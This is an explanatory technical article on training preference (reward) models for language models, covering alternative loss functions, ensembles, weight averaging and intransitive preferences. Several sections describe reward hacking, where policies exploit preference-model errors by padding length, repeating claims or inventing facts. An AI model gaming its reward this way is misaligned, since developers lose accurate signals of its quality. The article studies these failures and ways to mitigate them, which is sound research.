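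Lambert gives Starling, an early family of open chat models, as an example of this loss in use. We can't tell from Starling's success how much the loss contributed, because Starling's data also differed from other models' data. A simpler way to handle a ranking is to split it into pairs and train on them together. OpenAI found for InstructGPT that shuffling the pairs from one ranking into the dataset led to overfitting, because they all share a prompt. It instead put them in the same training batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 sometimes edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses.

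Label smoothing deals with wrong labels. It replaces the certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability $p$:

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

A developer who thinks one label in 20 is wrong sets $p$ to 0.95. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is 2.9, so smoothing limits the gap, whereas a margin widens it. Developers can also vary $p$ with the strength of preference, for example from 0.95 for the strongest down to 0.65 for the weakest. Setting $p$ to 0.5 treats the pair as a tie and pulls the two scores together.

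Smoothing only slightly reduces the influence of an individual wrong label, even though it is meant to account for such mistakes. Suppose the model scores one response 5 points higher, and a careless annotator picks the other. The standard loss pushes the scores towards the wrong label with a gradient of 0.99, and smoothing with $p$ = 0.95 reduces this only to 0.94. Christiano and colleagues' formula, in which people answer at random 10% of the time, also implies that one label in 20 is wrong, but its gradient here is only 0.11. Under this formula, a label that contradicts a very wide gap is probably a mistake, so it has little effect on training.

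Focal loss takes almost the opposite approach and concentrates on the pairs that are hard for the model. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the standard loss by $(1-P)^\gamma$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, and by a weight based on the strength of preference. With $\gamma = 2$, a pair predicted at 0.95 keeps 0.25% of its loss, while a pair predicted at 0.62 keeps 14%. Focal loss assumes that hard pairs are informative, but mislabelled pairs also look hard, so it depends more heavily on clean data.

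### Learning the thresholds

A margin treats "slightly better" as a minimum. It can widen the gap between the two scores but never narrow it, even though an annotator who marks a response as slightly better is also indicating that it is not much better. The sizes of the margins are also guesses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories.

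The method divides the line of possible score gaps into segments, one for each mark an annotator can give, with ties in the middle. Write $s$ for A's score minus B's, and $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ for the ends of the segment that belongs to a given mark. The probability of that mark is

$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the mark the annotator actually gave. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network.

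Suppose the thresholds on A's side are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images on B's side, and A scores 1 point higher than B. The model then predicts a 20% chance of a tie, 24% for A slightly better, 26% for A better and 12% for A much better. The remaining 18% is the chance that the annotator prefers B. If the gap were 5 points and the annotator marked A as only slightly better, the model would have given that mark a very low probability, so training would narrow the gap.

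With a single threshold on each side, ordinal regression is a version of Bradley-Terry with ties that statisticians have used since 1967. The loss for a win then has the same form as Meta's margin loss, so the margin can be interpreted as the threshold for a tie. Ordinal regression also adds losses for ties and weak preferences, which keep the gaps between scores from growing too wide.

Once the model places every pair in the right segment during training, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit. The researchers added a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. They found that forcing the thresholds to be symmetric usually worked better than letting each side vary freely. They also tried a version of the loss without probabilities, which penalised the score gap for each threshold it was on the wrong side of.

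The ordinal model was much better at predicting how strongly annotators preferred a response than preference models trained with margins, weights or soft labels. On 448 held-out comparisons, it came within one step of the annotators' mark 72.5% of the time. The other models did so at most 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to their scores. Consistently biased labels hardly changed the ordinal model's results, even when the researchers moved every label by one step, because the thresholds moved too.

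Strength marks still give only partial information about a score gap. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people's choices determine a gap only relative to the noise in their judgements. If the difference in quality and the noise are both twice as large for one prompt as for another, people's choices look the same for both. Under their model, known margins can separate the gap from the noise only if a prompt has at least two suitable comparisons. Most prompts in their data had only one pair of responses.

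### A distribution for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes what the model predicts about a single response. Instead of one number, the model gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{a} p_A(a) \sum_{b < a} p_B(b)$$

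Suppose response A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of being rated 1, 2 and 3, and response B has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A gets the higher rating with probability 0.55, B with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.29. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has a continuous distribution of one particular shape, and only its centre differs between responses.

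The paper's main argument for the method is that a wide distribution shows uncertainty, and one with two peaks could show disagreement between annotators. However, the loss partly discourages such distributions. The paper's analysis shows that moving probability to higher ratings for the chosen response, or to lower ratings for the rejected one, never makes the prediction worse. If a response appears in only one comparison, as most do, the loss is lowest when all its probability is at one end of the scale. Any spread that remains comes from similar responses that won in some comparisons and lost in others.

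To tie the ratings to actual quality, the researchers labelled some of the data good, normal or bad and trained the model to keep each response's probability in the matching part of the scale. This changed the average score across four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

The best new model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2% on the four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. This is weak evidence for the new loss function, because the two models started from different language models. On the test of human preferences, which is made up of chatbot users' choices, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3% and none of the new models exceeded 65.3%.

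### Whether the right order is enough

The methods above try to make scores and score gaps more meaningful, but Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a preference model only has to put responses in the right order. If three responses are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, a model that scores them 1, 4 and 9 will still pick the right one in best-of-N. They call a training method order-consistent if it leads to scores that rise whenever the true value rises. Bradley-Terry training has this property, and they also prove how quickly it converges as the data grow. Other methods are order-consistent too, so a preference model doesn't have to use the Bradley-Terry formula.

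Their alternative is ordinary classification. A developer labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, ignores which responses were paired, and trains any standard classifier to predict the label of a single response. The classifier's output serves as the score. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, the chosen one scores higher, so its error rate sets an upper limit on how many pairs can be in the wrong order.

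When training ignores the pairs, a good response that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible response. This evens out if opponents are chosen at random, because better responses then win more often, but not if developers pair strong responses with strong ones and weak with weak.

The choice of loss function seems to matter little when answers are either right or wrong. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) trained small scoring models to pick correct solutions and changed only the loss. A classification loss worked well, but a pairwise logistic loss and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once a response is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, sometimes did better.

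The argument about order is convincing for best-of-N but weaker for reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score. Suppose one policy always writes a response worth 2, while another writes responses worth 0 and 3 equally often. The first policy has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. Squaring the values keeps the responses in the same order, but the averages become 4 and 4.5, so training would favour the second policy. Developers who use a preference model for reinforcement learning therefore need the gaps between scores to reflect how much better one response is than another.

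### What training recovers when the formula is wrong

Bradley-Terry training is guaranteed to find the right choice probabilities only if some set of scores can reproduce them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what training finds when no such scores exist. They assume nothing about hidden scores, only that for each pair of responses, some true share of judgements favours the first. They prove that the standard loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between these true shares and the model's predictions, where each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, training therefore finds the scores whose predictions come closest to people's choices by this measure, which gives common pairs the most weight.

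When the formula is wrong, the scores depend on which pairs the developer collected, even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. If the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A first, C in the middle and B last, with 0.8 points between A and B. It then predicts that 60% of people prefer A to C, although 73% prefer C to A. If 80% of the comparisons had instead been between C and A, the same preferences would have put C first and A last.

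The researchers tested their result on 16 artificial items, using one set of choices that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and another designed to violate it. They built both sets to have the same best-fitting scores. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to about 131,000, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the formula, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't. In the second case, more data could never remove all of the remaining error, and a developer would not detect the problem by checking only whether the scores had settled.

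Pukdee and colleagues also show that the formula always fits data in which the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, one better than the other. Each response's score is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is to come from the better source than from the other. Pairs in which someone edited the losing response to produce the winner, such as Llama 3's edited responses, clearly break this condition. Pukdee and colleagues treat such pairs as a warning sign, though some data that break the condition still fit the formula.

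None of the single-score losses described above fully escapes this problem. They only change which approximation the model settles on.

### How large the gains are

Side-by-side comparisons differ on whether a new loss helps. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested several losses on its 80,000 pairs, and the standard loss had the best RewardBench average, at 93.8%. Focal loss and losses that rescaled the score gap did better in some categories but worse in chat. This seems to conflict with Nvidia's result, where weighting by strength gained 1.2 points.

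The data may explain the difference. Nvidia's annotators had marked the strength of each preference, and the weighted loss used that information. Another preference model had labelled almost three quarters of the Skywork pairs, and focal loss only changes how much weight each existing label gets. A new loss is more likely to help when it uses information that the standard one leaves out.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two Nvidia datasets that mark preference strength, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for a total of six settings. The table shows each loss's average result across the six settings and the number of settings in which it performed best.

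| Loss | RewardBench | First in | RM-Bench | First in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 0 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Weighted by strength | 76.8 | 2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 1 | 59.9 | 0 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 3 | 63.8 | 4 |
| Ordinal, free thresholds | 75.1 | 0 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Ordinal, penalty for each threshold | 75.3 | 0 | 60.7 | 1 |

Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks, by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. It was the most consistent of the losses, but it came first in only half the settings on RewardBench. The older methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks, with weighting beating the margin in five of six settings on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench. The starting language model often mattered more than the loss. With soft labels on HelpSteer2, the RewardBench average ranged from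 69.4% to 80.7% across the three models.

The table omits the standard loss, which is the comparison a developer would most want to see. That loss appears only in an error analysis for one setting, where the model trained with it made 433 mistakes on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282. The figure of 282 is hard to reconcile with the ordinal model's 84.3% average for the same setting in the main results, which implies roughly 400 or more mistakes among the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. The researchers may have measured the two differently.

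Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's mistakes were much milder, with an average gap of 0.5 in favour of the wrong response, compared with 3.8 for the standard loss. Part of this difference may be due to scale, because the penalty on large thresholds encourages smaller scores throughout. The comparison doesn't show how wide the gaps were on pairs that each model got right.

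Changing the data can have a larger effect than any of these losses. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple model with the standard loss on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, so only the data differed. On the same test questions, accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. The best training set came from the same source as the test, and the two weakest emphasised safety, whereas the test covered general requests. The test labels came from another preference model, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

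Lambert writes in his textbook that many popular projects have modified the Bradley-Terry loss, but their changes "have not solidified into a single best practice". The work published in 2026 supports him. Afsharrad and colleagues turn strength marks into learned thresholds. *AdaJudge* uses the square root of these marks as a weight and adds a focal term. In September, Khorasani and colleagues returned to margins and divided them by a learned measure of how uncertain each prompt is.

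Khorasani and colleagues applied their loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. Their largest policy won 65% to 68% of contests against one trained with ordinary DPO, with a Skywork preference model as the judge. Their method also corrects for response length, so the margin may account for only part of the improvement.

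Ordinal regression is the strongest candidate for the standard loss on data that records how strongly annotators prefer one response, because it has a clear model of how they use the scale and the best average results. Tests so far have used thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons, far fewer than Meta had when it dropped the margin term.

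## The case for ensembles

Changing the loss function still produces a single preference model. Researchers who favour ensembles usually keep the standard loss, train several preference models and combine their scores. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks in 2017. Researchers returned to the idea for language models after Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, because an ensemble can help developers notice when a score is unreliable.

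### What disagreement reveals

The argument for ensembles starts from the observation that preference models make more mistakes on responses unlike their training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected responses that policies wrote during reinforcement learning and looked for tokens that a model of the preference data gave no chance of appearing at that point in the text. They paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and judged the pairs with a gold reward model. The preference model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs without such tokens, but only 58.1% of pairs with them.

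Optimization makes unfamiliar responses more common, and in this experiment their share rose as training went on. Searching for high scores also favours overrated responses, and the effect grows with the number of responses searched. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the model's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be 1.8 points too high on average. With 1,000 responses, it will be 3.2 points too high.

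If four models make independent errors of this size, averaging their scores halves the standard deviation, so the two figures fall to 0.9 and 1.6. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that ensembles reduce overoptimization if their members are unbiased, but warns that models built from the same base may share errors.

An ensemble can also show which scores to distrust. Separately trained models should agree on familiar responses, because the training data largely determine those scores. Scores for unfamiliar responses depend more on chance, such as the network's random starting values, so the models are more likely to disagree. Gopalan (2024), in a talk called *Towards Reliable Alignment*, described training ten preference models independently on the same standard dataset. Their scores for an ordinary question and answer about Superman differed considerably,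 and he reported that such differences were common across a large test set.

Developers can't easily avoid the problem by testing several models and keeping the best. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models that differed only in their random seeds. The model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons was safe to optimise against, while others with lower losses led to overoptimisation.

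Disagreement between the models in an ensemble measures uncertainty from having too little data, which is different from noise in people's choices. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and the data contain thousands of similar pairs, every model will learn roughly the same score gap. The models will then agree, even though the next annotator's choice remains uncertain.

Noise makes an ensemble's members less reliable when data are limited. Coste and colleagues found that members disagreed much more when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. Members trained on the same wrong labels can all memorise the same mistakes, and Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) found in *WARM* that averaging their scores does not remove these mistakes.

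### Three ways to combine scores

Let $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ be the scores that $k$ preference models give to the same response. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine them. The simplest is the mean:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

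$$R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much disagreement counts against a response.

The table applies all three rules to two responses, with four models and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
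|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 2.48 |

A has the higher mean, but only because model 4 gives it a 6. If model 4 is wrong, training on the mean will teach the policy to write more responses like A. B wins under the other two rules, but the result of the variance rule depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, A scores 2.7 and B scores 2.5, so A wins.

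The two cautious rules can also give different results. If model 1 had scored B at 1.6 instead of 2.2, A would win under the worst-case rule, by 2.0 to 1.6, but B would still win under the variance rule, by 2.25 to 1.5. This is because the worst-case rule uses only the lowest score, whereas the variance rule uses all four.

The worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. But its estimates can be so conservative that it limits how much the policy improves.

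Both cautious rules also need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a zero point, so one model might score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. This wouldn't change which response has the highest mean, but that model's score would almost always be the lowest, and so the one the worst-case rule uses. The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale too, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

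### Testing ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a large preference model replaces the human judge. In their version, this gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of tools for simulating human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other preference models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

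The experiment had four steps:

1. The starting policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. In a second version of the data, they swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.
3. They trained five preference models on the same data. Only the random seeds differed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.
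4. They optimised against each single model and against the five combined, then measured the results with the gold model.

For best-of-N, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. With 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization in either case. The mean rule did when the labels were noisy, because a response could still be selected if a single member scored it far too high.

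These percentages are hard to interpret because preference scores have no natural zero. The paper also reports how often the gold model scores each ensemble's final responses above those from a single model. The table gives these win rates for noisy labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Size of each preference model | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, variance rule | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance rule |
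|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 | – | 63.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

The 75% improvement in score therefore corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, a useful but much less dramatic gain. In best-of-N, plain averaging gave most of the improvement. In reinforcement learning, subtracting the variance added another 7 to 8 points, although the win rates varied by about 3 points depending on which single model the ensemble faced. Subtracting the variance probably helps more in reinforcement learning because a policy in training can keep moving towards responses that one member of the ensemble overrates, while best-of-N can only choose from what the starting model writes.

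The amount of disagreement during reinforcement learning supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the members rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but increased by only about 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.1$.

The cautious rules reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. With either rule, a small penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with almost no loss of quality. A single preference model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then finished with a much lower gold score. An ensemble can therefore let the policy change more before it starts to exploit errors. With the small penalty, the gold score stayed stable even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

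Ensembles still helped with larger preference models and more training data, so they add to the benefits of scaling. Four members worked almost as well as five, while three were noticeably worse. Training the extra models takes fairly little computation because each one starts from an existing language model. Scoring the policy's responses is a larger burden, since five models need five times the memory and computation of one.

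In the paper's sample answers, the ensembles stopped the policy from earning a high score through length, but not from inventing facts. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules didn't repeat themselves, but they put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14.

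This is good evidence that ensembles work when the errors come mainly from chance. But the wrong labels were random swaps, whereas tired annotators tend to make similar mistakes, such as choosing the longer answer. The models were also all small. With real human preferences, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when developers regularly retrain the preference model on fresh human choices, which would make the policy's new responses more familiar to it.

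### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted the benefits of an ensemble without running several models. Their method, WARM, trains several preference models and averages their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce a single network of the original size.

Averaging the models' weights works here because all the models start from the same pretrained language model and stay close enough together that networks with weights between theirs also work well. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. When the researchers mixed two models' weights in different proportions, the resulting model was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. The models must still differ enough for averaging to help, so the researchers varied the learning rate, the order of the data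 and the exact checkpoint from which each model started.

With 25% of the training labels swapped, the weight-averaged network also memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the average of two models' scores did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of responses. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns to use a given feature of the text with probability $p$. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to $p$, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to $p^2$, because the averaging scales the feature by $p$ in each layer.

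If 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a quirk of some wrong labels, averaging the runs' scores scales the feature by 0.9 and the quirk by 0.2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Averaging the runs' weights instead scales the feature by 0.81 and the quirk by 0.04, a ratio of about 20 to 1, so the quirk nearly disappears. The same reasoning implies that WARM keeps a mistake that nearly every run learns.

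The researchers tested the method on summaries of online posts. A policy trained against WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single preference model. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization longer than averaging six, but the best summaries were no better. The researchers suspect this was because the four extra models were less accurate.

A large language model supplied the training labels, and the same labelling method decided the win rates, so these results measure agreement with that AI judge rather than with people. The rival ensemble, which averaged scores, had only two members to limit computation. WARM beat it even in the fairest comparison, where both used two models, but this doesn't establish how WARM compares with the five-member ensembles and cautious rules that Coste and colleagues tested. WARM also provides no signal of disagreement, because its single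 network produces a single score.

### Sharing most of the network

Another way to save memory is to keep several scores but share most of the computation behind them. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) put ten scoring heads, or final layers, on one frozen language model. The ensemble took up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten separate models, and it needs only one pass through the large network for each response. But all ten heads take the same internal state as input, so their disagreement can't reveal anything the shared network fails to represent.

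Low-rank adapters allow more variety. An adapter leaves the original network unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix. *Helping or Herding?* mentions a 2023 ensemble of this kind by Zhai and colleagues. An ensemble of five adapters saves a great deal of memory, but it still needs five passes to score a response because each adapter changes the computation inside the network.

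*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) combines a shared network with weight averaging. Fu and Xue make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers in a language model. One expert is always active, and a small routing network picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. This mixture of experts lets different parts of the preference model specialise. After training the model on preference data, they merge the experts into one ordinary layer by weighted averaging. The shared expert gets a fixed weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets how the others divide the remaining 0.25.

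Training requires the extra experts, but the finished preference model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, policies trained against the merged models with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than those trained against a four-member ensemble or a three-model version of WARM. The gold scores still declined after their peak, so the method did not eliminate overoptimization. The method was also sensitive to the weight of the shared expert. The policy learned to exploit the preference model when the weight was 0.1 and had the lowest final gold score when it was 0.9.

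The gains in agreement with annotators are less convincing because the starting scores were so low. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model ranked correctly. The merged models had six active experts.

| Base model | Type | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Web-based answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Ordinary | 38.6 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Merged | 50.8 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
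| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Ordinary | 48.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Merged | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.8 |

The largest gain, 12 points on harmlessness, only brought the Qwen model up to the level of guessing. On helpfulness, where the ordinary model already worked reasonably well, the gain was 1.4 points.

### Using uncertainty during training

Banerjee and Gopalan propose leaving the scores unchanged and limiting how far the policy moves in directions where the preference model is unsure. The variance rule, by contrast, lowers the score of every uncertain response, including those that the starting model already wrote. Under Banerjee and Gopalan's method, the policy can keep writing such responses as often as before, but it is penalized more for making them more common.

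Gopalan compares this to a gambler choosing between slot machines with uncertain payouts, who may do better with a reliable machine than with one whose estimated payout is slightly higher but very uncertain. The aim is to reduce the risk of a bad result, though the average result may also be worse. In Banerjee and Gopalan's experiments with the ten-headed model, the policies had a lower average reward than those from standard reinforcement learning, but their rewards varied less.

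Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a developer wants to avoid making the model worse. Suppose standard training improves quality by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while cautious training improves it by 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the results follow a bell curve, standard training leaves the model worse than it started 16% of the time, compared with 2% for cautious training. Banerjee and two co-authors later proved in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) that taking the variance into account reduces the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one.

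Other methods need only one preference model. Dai and colleagues address the tokens that never appear in the preference data. They keep the part of the preference model that predicts the next token, so the same network can score a response and detect unfamiliar text. During reinforcement learning, unfamiliar tokens get the lowest possible value, while the values of familiar ones stay the same. An ensemble's conservative rules, by contrast, can also lower the scores of good, familiar responses.

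*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) uses a single model to estimate how easily each training step could go in the wrong direction. Many current training algorithms have the policy write several responses to a prompt, then calculate each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An error in the preference model matters most when it flips this sign, because training then encourages a response that it should discourage.

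The method asks how much the preference model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. That layer multiplies the network's internal state for a response, a list of numbers $h_j$, by a list of weights. With $A_j$ for the advantage and $\bar{h}$ for the group's average internal state, the smallest change that can flip the sign has the size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

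A small $\Delta_j$ means the response is only slightly better or worse than average, or its internal state is far from those of the other responses in the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error the developer wants to guard against.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but their internal states are 2 and 6 away from the group's average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, so the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3. Training now encourages the first response half as strongly as before and discourages the second, even though the preference model gave both the same score. In practice, the researchers set $\epsilon$ separately for each batch, based on its values of $\Delta_j$.

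The calculation uses only numbers that the preference model already produces, so it needs neither extra models nor the original preference data. The researchers tested it on summaries and general instructions with two families of language models. In most settings, its policies had the highest win rate according to a gold model, ahead of standard training, Dai and colleagues' method and an ensemble with the variance rule. But the method accounts only for errors in the final layer. If the network's internal state for a bad response closely resembles that of a good one, the advantage can be large, positive and hard to turn negative, and training will encourage the bad response almost as strongly as before.

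## The case against a single score: preferences that run in circles

A new loss function changes a preference model's scores, and an ensemble averages the scores of several models, but each response still gets a single score. Some critics object to this because a single score can't represent intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### A cycle that no score can fit

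Suppose an annotator judges three responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever response wins on more of the three.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The annotator's choices run in a circle even though the annotator has correctly followed a sensible rule, which is to choose the response that is better on two of the three criteria.

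Scores can't do this. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a short proof that also covers probabilities. For any three scores, the gaps around the circle cancel out:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, the Bradley-Terry formula requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, for each pair. These three gaps add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero for A, B and C to each have a single score.

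A preference model that ranks A above B and B above C agrees with two thirds of the choices on each of those pairs, but with only one third of the choices between A and C. Its average agreement is 56%, while a model that could represent the cycle would reach 67%.

### One person or many

The same table could describe three people, one who cares only about accuracy, one about brevity and one about tone. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with two of the three people agreeing on each pair. In voting theory, this is called the Condorcet paradox. Preference data usually pool many annotators' choices, so a preference model can't distinguish a cycle in one person's choices from a cycle created by pooling.

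The two kinds need different remedies. If one person's choices run in a circle, no score can describe even that person. A pooled cycle disappears once the model knows who is choosing, because each annotator then has their own consistent scores. (Pooling people who disagree can also cause problems without any cycle.)

Pooled cycles are also weaker. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so the probabilities of the three preferences can't add up to more than 2, and the smallest can't exceed two thirds. A pooled cycle therefore lowers a single score's agreement on the three pairs by at most 11 percentage points, from 67% to 56%. For a person who always chose in a circle, the drop would be 33 points.

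### Models that compare two responses

The most direct alternative is a network that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) starts with a language model prompted to judge which of two answers is better, then trains it on human choices. Each pair gets its own probability, so the probabilities don't have to fit a ranking.

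Pukdee and colleagues found that when scores are fitted to a cycle, they depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect. With enough data, a pairwise model also avoids this problem, because it can learn the right probability for each pair however often the other pairs appear. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

Pairwise models need more computation than preference models, and the order of the responses can affect their judgments. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of the network, while a preference model needs only 100. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests language models as judges of long answers, swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 by almost two percentage points.

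The general preference model avoids both problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each response's score with a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - a_j b_i$$

Swapping the responses only changes the sign, so their order doesn't affect which one is preferred. The network runs once for each response, and the comparisons then need only simple arithmetic. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the score.

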